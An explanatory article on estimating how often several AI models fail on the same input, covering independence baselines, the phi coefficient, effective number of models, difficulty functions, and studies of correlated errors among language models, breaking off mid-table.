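# Estimating the probability that several AI models fail at the same time

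## What is being estimated when several models may fail together?

People who use artificial intelligence often rely on several models at once. A company may put the same question to five language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and act on the most common answer. It may have one model write code and a second model review it. Sometimes nobody plans the arrangement, as when ten employers buy ten different screening systems and the same applicant is screened by all ten. Using several models is safer than using one only to the extent that they make mistakes on different inputs, because a vote among five models can't produce the right answer to a question that all five get wrong.

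Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers from two universities, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

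The quantity to estimate is the probability that at least a chosen number of models fail on the same input.

### Notation and target

For a given input, the error indicator E_i is 1 if model i fails and 0 otherwise. Its value depends on a definition of failure that has to be chosen beforehand. Ron and colleagues count a program as wrong if even one of its 241 output bits differs from the output of a reference program. A less strict rule would give different numbers throughout.

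The marginal error rate p_i is the probability that E_i = 1 for an input drawn from the usage distribution (also called the operational profile), which is how often different inputs occur in deployment. Ron and colleagues drew their simulated radar data uniformly at random, which suits a test of independence. A real missile interceptor would encounter some radar tracks far more often than others, so its rate of joint failure could be higher or lower than the one in the experiment.

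The failure count S = E_1 + … + E_m is the number of the m models that fail on the same input. A threshold failure is the event S ≥ k, where k depends on the use. The all-fail rate A is the probability that every model fails, which is the case k = m. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a good reason to treat A separately. A system that always outputs the answer of one of its members can be right on at most a share 1 − A of inputs, whether it holds a vote, sends each question to the model that seems best suited, or passes hard questions up a chain.

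Marginal error rates do not determine the distribution of S. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies are hiring from the same ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no candidate is rejected twice, everyone gets at least two offers.

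A full description of joint failure gives the probability of every failure pattern. Three models have eight patterns, from "none fails" through "only the first and third fail" to "all fail", and m models have 2^m. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a full description takes 2^m − 1 numbers, as *Dependencies in Multiplex Networks* (2026) notes for 0/1 variables in general. For two models, these are the two error rates and one number for the pair. For 15 models, there are 32,767 numbers, of which 15 are error rates, 105 belong to pairs, and the rest describe interactions among three or more models. *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution* (2012) provides the general form of these interactions.

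No realistic test has enough questions to show every pattern of failures. Even if each question in a 305-question test produced a different pattern, more than 99% of the patterns for 15 models would go unobserved. An analyst can instead count the questions on which S ≥ k. This works when the event is common, but an event that happens on one input in a thousand will most likely not appear in 305 questions. For such rare events, the analyst can either assume a form for the dependence that reduces thousands of unknowns to a handful, or assume nothing and accept a range instead of a single number.

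### Three kinds of joint failure

"The models failed together" can mean that every model is wrong, that every model gives the same wrong answer, or that a majority is wrong. The rates of these events can differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 four-option questions. All 15 models were wrong on five questions (1.6%), while a majority vote among them was wrong on 15.7%. Using the all-fail rate to estimate the risk of a wrong vote would therefore have understated that risk nearly tenfold.

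Models that miss the same question may still choose different wrong answers. In the Colombian test, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On an older and larger test, unanimous agreement on a wrong answer was rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in which those questions had ten options each. All 37 gave the same wrong answer on only one question, and 36 of them did so on six others. In six of these seven questions, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

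Which event matters depends on who is relying on the models.

When a question has only two possible answers, a vote among an odd number of models fails exactly when most of them are wrong, that is, when S ≥ (m + 1)/2. With more options, the right answer can win even when most models are wrong, because the wrong votes may be split. For example, if two of five models are right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the right answer wins with two votes. The probability that at least half the models fail is therefore an upper limit on the error rate of a vote won by the most common answer, and the error rate comes close to that limit when the wrong models agree. Ron and colleagues cautiously count a voting group as failed whenever at least half of its members fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match.

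A checker lets an error through when it makes the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening when one model grades another against its own answers: the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it has made the same mistake. A checker that makes a different mistake will still disagree, which can prompt a person to review the answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the simplest version, in which two models judge the same claims true or false, and uses the term "false agreement" for cases where both accept a false claim. Its false-agreement rates are percentages of the false claims only. If 20% of incoming claims are false, a false-agreement rate of 10% means that 2% of incoming claims are false and pass both models.

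For a person whom every deployed system turns away, the only event that matters is S = m, whether or not the wrong answers match. Someone whose accent no voice assistant on the market can understand is no better off if each one mishears it differently. Toups and colleagues call this outcome systemic failure. Kim and colleagues measure a related quantity, systemic exclusion, which is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. That share includes people whom every firm was right to reject, so turning it into an all-fail rate requires marking which rejections were mistakes.

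### The independent baseline

Suppose that five models each fail on 10% of inputs, and that the failure of one has no bearing on the failure of another. The failure count then follows the binomial distribution:

P(S = s) = C(m, s) p^s (1 − p)^(m − s)

Here C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s models out of m. Exactly three models fail with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, exactly four with probability 0.045%, and all five with probability 0.001%. The sum, about 0.86%, is the chance of a wrong majority. A majority of five models would thus be wrong much less often than a single model, which fails 10% of the time, and using nine models would bring the figure down to about 0.09%. This is the arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and much of the enthusiasm for panels of models.

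Real models have unequal error rates, p_i. If they fail independently, the number of failures follows the Poisson-binomial distribution. The probability of each pattern of failures is the product of p_i for every model that fails and 1 − p_i for every model that does not, and the probability of an event is the sum over the patterns that belong to it. For three models with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the probability that none fails is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4%, and the probability that exactly one fails is 28.3%. The remaining 3.3% is the probability that two or more fail, which makes the majority wrong.

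These figures are a baseline for comparison, not a forecast. Toups and colleagues applied the same calculation to three commercial speech recognisers with error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% on one set of spoken commands. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. Toups and colleagues considered the objection that a fair baseline should allow for some recordings being hard, but kept independence for their main comparison because an input can be hard for one class of models and easy for another. That choice seems right for a baseline, since a person who receives the wrong result is no better off for knowing that the input was hard.

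### Two models and the phi coefficient

For two models a single extra number closes the gap between the baseline and the truth. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two error indicators. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same inputs. The product E_1 E_2 equals 1 only when both models fail, so its average is P(both fail), and the covariance of the two indicators is P(both fail) − p_1 p_2. The standard deviation of a 0/1 variable is √(p(1 − p)). Since a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it follows that

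P(both fail) = p_1 p_2 + φ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2))

Gorbett and colleagues use this identity to split shared error into a part due to inaccuracy and a part due to correlation. If a model fails on 10% of inputs and a checker fails on 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of inputs. With φ = 0.3, the correlation term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.0%, bringing the total to 2.5%, roughly five times the rate for independent errors.

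The checker fails on 5% of inputs, so the overlap cannot exceed 5% and φ cannot exceed 0.69 for this pair. A φ of 0.6 is therefore near the maximum for this pair but well below the maximum of 1 for two equally accurate models, so comparing raw φ values between pairs can be somewhat misleading.

The identity also shows how a search for variety can backfire. Replace the checker by a more unusual one, with φ of only 0.1 but an error rate of 15%. The two models now fail together on 2.6% of inputs, slightly more than before. (The latent correlation, which some of the models of joint failure use instead, is a different quantity and usually a larger one for the same pair.)

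### The effective number of models

With more than two models, researchers often compress all the pairwise correlations into an effective number of models. The derivation starts from the average error on an input, S/m, and asks how much it varies from input to input. Let every model have error rate p and every pair the same φ. Each indicator has variance p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of φ p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by m² gives

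Var(S/m) = p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)φ] / m

For n independent models the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n yields

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

Five models with φ = 0.4 have an effective number of 1.9. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so with φ = 0.4 it never exceeds 2.5, however many models are added. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, points out that under constant positive correlation, the variance of the vote total, divided by the number of voters, grows without limit, so the usual proof that a big enough vote settles on one answer no longer applies.

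Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Different Models, Shared Failures* that the formula also holds exactly for unequal correlations, with φ as their mean, provided that the indicators have equal variances. In their study of models that outline organs and lesions in medical images, the effective number depended heavily on the definition of failure. For groups of four models that outlined a chamber of the heart, it averaged 1.6 when only the worst third of outlines counted as failures, and 2.4 under a stricter standard.

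The number can also describe different things. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label the same sentences on three language tasks. By the formula above, the panel was worth about two independent votes on every task. They also estimated that between 2.3 and 3.8 human annotators would match the panel's accuracy in reproducing the spread of human opinion.

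Treating the effective number as a count of independent voters gives an unreliable estimate of how often all the models fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The mean φ was 0.39 and the effective number was 2.18. The models' error rates averaged 32.5%, so 2.18 independent voters would all be wrong on 0.325^2.18, or 8.6%, of items. All nine models were actually wrong on 5.1%. The estimate of 8.6% is much closer than the 0.004% expected from nine independent voters, but it is still too high by more than half, and in another test the same method could give an estimate that is too low.

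The trouble is that the effective number comes from a variance, and many distributions of S share a variance. Here are two imaginary pools of three models, in which the models are interchangeable:

| | Pool X | Pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 10% |
| φ for each pair | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of models | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| No model fails | 82% | 78% |
| Exactly one fails | 6% | 18% |
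| Exactly two fail | 12% | 0% |
| All three fail | 0% | 4% |
| Majority wrong | 12% | 4% |

Pools X and Y have identical statistics for single models and for pairs. Yet in pool X the vote does worse than any of the individual models, while in pool Y it removes more than half of the errors. Pool X is better for someone who needs just one of the three systems to work, because at least one always does. Pool Y is better for someone who relies on the vote. Chen proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the all-fail rate.

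## How strongly do the errors of current models coincide?

Models that fail on the same input do not always give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, multiply two rates to calculate how often two models make an identical error. The first is the overlap, which is the share of questions on which both models are wrong, among those on which at least one is wrong. The second is the match rate, which is the share of joint failures on which the two wrong answers are the same. With an overlap of 10% and a match rate of 60%, the models would make an identical error on 6% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. They would disagree on the other 94%, which might alert somebody to the error.

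Many published figures give only the overlap or only the match rate, and a high value of one says little about the other.

### How often wrong answers match

The best-known figure comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

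Random choice is a lenient baseline, because models may favour certain answer positions whatever the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that keeps each model's distribution of wrong answers. On 46 graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still matched the wrong answers of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more often than this baseline predicts (p = 0.003 and 0.005). With Claude Opus 4.7 the excess was not significant, but that comparison included only 12 joint errors.

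Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs match most. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there: if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their match rate was 13.5 points higher. (The corresponding figure for Hugging Face is 5 points.)

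Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. In the response table published as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, the two have the same accuracy to four digits. Buying both would have provided almost no independent second opinion, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

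The HELM result is dated, because the most accurate of the 71 models in the same table was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which answered 87.6% of questions correctly.

To see how such similarity could affect people, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants, rightly or wrongly, got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, that share would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%.

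### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

The effect of accuracy in that regression is worrying, because it suggests that models become worse at checking one another as they improve. But accurate models also agree more for an innocent reason, which is that they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that removes this effect. Like several older measures, it has the form

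similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On the measure used by Goel and colleagues, 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. An earlier measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, so two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues instead count agreement on the answer itself. They also use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so that a model split 51 to 49 between two options isn't counted as completely disagreeing with one split 49 to 51.

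Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement by summing p_1(o) × p_2(o) over the options for each question, where p_i(o) is the probability that model i gives to option o, and then averaging over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they put the same average probability on the right answer as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. If they agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

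Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. They also checked whether hard questions explain the trend and found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions.

The comparison is between strong and weak models on one leaderboard and does not follow developers over time, so I would not read it as proof that progress itself makes models more alike. The assumption of an even spread over wrong options is also a weak point, because an especially plausible wrong option raises the measured similarity of any two models that choose it. As models improve, questions with faulty answer keys also make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

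When errors are rare, flawed questions and grading mistakes can make up a large share of the apparent joint failures. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families that was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the six were removed as flawed after inspection. In one of the remaining four, all the models answered 1900 kJ/mol and the answer key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity in another unit. On 530 mathematics problems, the panel was never unanimously wrong.

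### Deployed systems and shared components

Before language models took over many of these tasks, Toups and colleagues measured the joint failures of commercial classifiers that customers were already using. They had predictions from 2020 to 2022 on eleven datasets, with three competing systems for each. On every dataset, the three systems were all right more often than independence predicts, and also all wrong more often. Three of the datasets show how the excess varies:

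| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The observed rate is 4 times the rate expected under independence in the first row, 9 times in the second and about 200 times in the third. When error rates are small, their product is tiny, and even a modest number of shared failures exceeds it many times over. The high ratio for the speech systems therefore doesn't show that they are the most alike. Toups and colleagues found more consistently that the all-fail rate was often about half the error rate of the best system, although in the last row it is closer to an eighth.

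Improvements to single systems did little for the people whom all three systems failed. Both competitors also failed on 27% of the inputs that an improving system had previously got wrong, but these inputs accounted for only about 10% of the improvement. When Amazon's sentiment classifier improved on one set of reviews, it corrected 303 errors, and at least one competitor had already been right on each of them.

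Insurers are interested in errors that affect many customers at once. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a paper from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, examines three things that separately deployed models may share.

Training data is one factor in how strongly models' errors coincide. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same data and compared their errors. For predictions of Californian house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated, with correlations above 0.7 among two tree-based methods and a generalised additive model. For small images, two convolutional networks, a type of model designed for images, made similar errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of the other models. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to classify financial news than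 among the image models, which fits with the language models' similar internal design.

Eight house-price models that each lacked a different input feature still had moderately to strongly correlated errors, presumably because the remaining inputs carried most of the information.

Li and colleagues studied models adapted from a shared foundation model (a large general model that others build on). They correlated one adapted model's average error on its test set with another's average error on a different test set, and reported substantial correlation. This is useful to an insurer who wants to know whether a weak foundation model will produce many bad products, but it does not give the probability that two products fail on the same input. The sizes of the correlations also may not carry over to commercial systems, because Li and colleagues trained on small samples and did not try to make the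 models accurate.

### What changes when the second model comes from another supplier

Comparisons between existing models cannot easily separate the effect of the supplier from the effects of their other differences. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied only the second of two agents. The first always ran Mistral Small 24B and handed its work to the second. The experiment had preregistered hypotheses and included 18,000 missions, 6,000 in each condition. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code determined whether each agent had failed.

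| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | Mistral Small 24B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, observed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
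| Highest possible φ | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Replacing the second copy with a different model significantly reduced the association between failures by every statistic they used. Whether the different model came from the same vendor or another one made no consistent difference.

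Some of the association here probably arose because the first agent's bad work ruined the second agent's, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in two further arrangements whose agents never saw each other's output. One of these also contained a pair of identical models that stayed the same in all three conditions. The association within that pair did not change, so the substituted model lowered the association elsewhere, not drift between runs.

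The finding about vendors is less certain than the finding about models. Each vendor condition used only one substitute, and in the parallel-agent arrangement the odds ratio fell somewhat further when the vendor changed, so changing vendor may still have a small benefit. All three models were also small and failed on more than a third of the missions, a much higher rate than most people would accept in a deployed system.

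The rates at which both agents fail are the most discouraging figures for someone who relies on the second agent to catch mistakes. Using Gemma as the second agent lowered the rate from 36.3% to 33.1%. Using Ministral raised it to 38.2% because Ministral itself failed so often, even though its errors were less strongly associated with the first agent's.

### Why φ and the odds ratio can disagree

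The change from Ministral to Gemma raised φ from 0.75 to 0.82, indicating that the agents' failures became more alike. The odds ratio fell slightly, which would indicate that they became less alike, but the difference is within sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two measures to the unequal error rates in the Ministral condition.

Unequal error rates limit how high φ can go. With rates of 39% and 51%, the highest possible φ is 0.79, so the observed 0.75 is 94% of the maximum. For Gemma, whose error rate is close to its partner's, the maximum is 0.98, so the observed 0.82 is 84% of it. Dividing φ by its maximum, as Gorbett and colleagues do alongside the raw figure, therefore reverses the ranking. Unequal error rates also limit the overlap, since its denominator includes missions on which only one agent failed.

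The odds ratio avoids this ceiling. In the condition with two copies of one model, the first agent failed on 2,366 missions. The second failed on 2,177 of these and succeeded on 189, so its odds of failure were 11.5 to 1. When the first agent succeeded, the second failed 52 times and succeeded 3,582 times, so its odds of failure were 1 to 69. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 793. (Bhardwaj and colleagues add one half to each count, which keeps the ratio finite when a count is zero and gives the 784 in the table.) If the second agent's odds of failure doubled in both situations, the ratio would stay the same.

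The odds ratio isn't a probability of joint failure, but together with the two error rates it determines one. If x is the probability that both models fail, then

x (1 − p_1 − p_2 + x) = OR × (p_1 − x)(p_2 − x)

where OR is the odds ratio. Take the Gemma condition's ratio of 107 and suppose that two much better models, each with an error rate of 5%, had the same ratio. They would fail together on 3.3% of inputs, and their φ would be 0.64 instead of 0.82. A fall in φ between an old pair of models and a more accurate new pair may therefore reflect nothing but the lower error rates.

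The experiment gives reason for caution about applying one pair's odds ratio to another pair. In a smaller run, Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent. It failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33, plus 80 others. The counts imply a φ of 0.53, which is the highest value these error rates allow but lower than in any of the main conditions. The odds ratio is nearly 1,500, the largest in the study. But it depends on the 0.5 that they added because there were no missions on which only Grok 4.5 failed, and they warn against ranking it above the others.

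### Lower correlation with almost the same joint error

Gorbett and colleagues tested supplier diversity in another way, with 15 openly available models from five families. They judged claims with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, φ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35 for pairs from different families, while the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

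The identity for two models, which adds a part due to correlation to the independent part p_1 p_2, explains how this can happen. Gorbett and colleagues calculated the two parts for the three families that had more than one model, using the first kind of probe:

| | Independent part | Part due to correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

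Using models from different families affects only the part of the joint error rate due to correlation. That part is half of the total, and changing family removed about a fifth of it. Without any correlation, the two models would still both accept about 5% of false claims. Lowering each model's error rate reduces both this 5% and the part due to correlation. By a rough calculation from the same-family row, cutting each model's error rate by 30% with φ unchanged would lower the joint rate to around 6%.

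The small gain from changing families may not be real, since it was no longer statistically significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Anyone choosing a checker would do better to measure the specific pair than to rely on model family.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that models from the same family do not reliably make more similar errors than models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model, rather than the two Qwen models. A second-stage model seemed to help more when the errors were less similar. Letting it replace the first judge gained 10 percentage points in the arrangement with the least similar errors and 3 points in the one with the most similar errors,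 though there were only six arrangements. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate numerical quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

This need not contradict the company effect that Kim and colleagues found. They studied hundreds of models and could detect a difference of two to seven points, which a study of 15 models might easily miss.

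### Choosing models by their behaviour

The text that models write may be a better guide than their supplier's name to how strongly their errors coincide. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared how well a compression program shortened two models' answers together and separately. Texts that share phrasing and structure compress well together. To remove the effect of length and of the characters used, they repeated the measurement after shuffling each text, and kept only the part of the distance between models that the shuffled texts did not predict. They call this remaining part inferred generative-process diversity.

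This distance, which involves no test questions, weakly predicts shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten. Two stronger methods of measuring meaning weakened the average correlation to −0.13 and −0.11.

The practical gain was also modest. Tieman and Markou scored every possible group of five models and picked the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for randomly chosen groups of equal accuracy. All five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in the random groups. Still, a tenth fewer wrong answers is worthwhile for a method that needs no labelled data from the task.

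The accuracy of a vote also depends on how accurate its members are. On the Colombian law benchmark of Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the vote beat that by almost ten points. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that were right less than 60% of the time. But correlation between the models' errors also made the vote much less accurate. If the 15 models had failed independently at their actual error rates, a majority would have been wrong on less than 2% of questions instead of 15.7%.

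In the Colombian data, models tended to agree more with models of similar ability than with models from the same vendor. The four strongest models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.AI, formed a cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The newest models

There are few measurements of how often models released since autumn 2026 fail together, and this cannot be calculated from each model's error rate alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, lists failure rates of about 2.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 3% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.07% of attempts. If Gemini failed every time GPT did, both would fail on about 2.2%, more than thirty times as often.

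*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents based on 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 61 programming tasks. All 12 succeeded on 14 tasks and all 12 failed on 9. GPT-6 Astra failed on 17 tasks, so more than half of its failures were on tasks that every other model also failed.

Four of the 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, failed on 18 tasks each. There were 10 tasks on which all four failed, but fewer than one would be expected if their failures were independent. Nine of those 10 were the tasks that none of the 12 models solved. On the other 52 tasks, each of the four failed 9, and a typical pair shared 3 of those failures (an overlap of 20%), compared with the 1 to 2 expected by chance. Most of the dependence among the four therefore came from the nine tasks that no model solved.

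## Why do separately built models fail on the same inputs?

All 12 coding agents failed the same nine programming tasks, which suggests that models can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. If a question is so hard that most models get it wrong, two models will often both get it wrong, even if they have nothing in common and their developers had no contact.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this idea into a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They wrote for NASA about programs for uses such as flight control, but the mathematics applies just as well to AI models.

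### The difficulty function

Different teams could write many programs for the same task, and each program has some probability of being the one a team produces. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. For AI models, the population is all the models that developers might have built.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Two of the programs fail on the third input. A team has a 20% chance of writing one of them and a 40% chance of writing the other, so the difficulty of that input is 60%.

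The mixing distribution is the distribution of difficulty over inputs, weighted by how often each input arrives in use. In the example, 99% of arriving inputs have a difficulty of 0, about 0.85% have a difficulty of 60% or 70%, and the rest lie in between. The average difficulty is the marginal error rate p, here 0.58%. The same programs would have a different mixing distribution if inputs arrived with different frequencies.

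### From difficulty to joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the m programs in use are independent draws from the population. On a fixed input x, each program then fails with probability θ(x), whatever the others do, and the failure count follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over inputs gives the probability of a threshold failure:

P(S ≥ k) = E[ Σ C(m, s) θ(X)^s (1 − θ(X))^(m − s) ]

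The sum runs from s = k to s = m, and E is the average over inputs X drawn from the usage distribution. When k = m, the formula reduces to the all-fail rate, A = E[θ(X)^m]. The mixing distribution is therefore enough to calculate these probabilities for any number of models.

With two models, the average of θ² is the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The probability that two models both fail exceeds the prediction under independence by the variance of difficulty. Dividing that variance by p(1 − p) gives the phi coefficient. The models are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every pair has the same phi coefficient.

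The models fail independently only if the variance in difficulty is zero, which means every input they can receive is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 we would expect if the coins were independent.

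Tails on the first coin is evidence of the condition that favours tails, but the coins do not influence each other. Similarly, one model's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so it raises the probability that a second model fails from p to p + Var(θ)/p. In the example with five inputs, that probability rises from 0.58% to 64%.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes (1987) for hardware components such as pumps, with the operating environment in place of the input. In both of the following cases, a single pump fails 10% of the time. If 10% of environments disable every pump and the rest disable none, a second pump adds no protection. If each pump instead has a 10% chance of failing independently in every environment, a second pump cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%.

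### How much a few hard inputs matter

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they made up mixing distributions that seemed plausible. In the main one, just under 99% of inputs have a difficulty of 0. The remaining inputs have difficulties from 1% to 10%, and each difficulty is half as common as the one a percentage point below it: 0.512% of inputs have a difficulty of 1%, 0.256% have 2%, and so on.

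Each program fails on average on about one in 5,000 inputs (2 × 10⁻⁴). If failures were independent, the probability that a majority of five programs fail on the same input would be about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. But some inputs are harder than others, and calculating this probability at each level of difficulty, then averaging over all inputs, gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than 25,000 times higher. Inputs on which a program has at least a 5% chance of failing make up only 0.06% of the total but account for more than half of these majority failures.

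The phi coefficient for this population is about 0.03. An analyst who saw such a low correlation might reasonably treat the programs as independent, and would then underestimate the majority's error rate by a factor of more than 10,000.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a vote needs to fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Their results for three populations are below, next to the number needed if failures were independent.

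| Average error rate | Highest difficulty of any input | Programs needed, if independent | Programs needed, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10% | 5 | 17 |
| 0.00005% | 5% | 3 | 9 |
| 0.00055% | 15% | 3 | 21 |

Programs from the third population are about 37 times more accurate than those from the first, but a majority vote needs more of them because the third population's hardest inputs are harder. When many programs vote, the majority fails almost only on the hardest inputs.

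### Why a larger vote can be worse

Most models get an input wrong if its difficulty is above one half, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate across all inputs approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share with a difficulty of exactly one half.

Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 60%, 10% have a difficulty of 10%, and all the others have a difficulty of 0. The majority's error rate then changes as follows:

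| Number of models | Errors on the hardest inputs | Errors on moderately hard inputs | Total |
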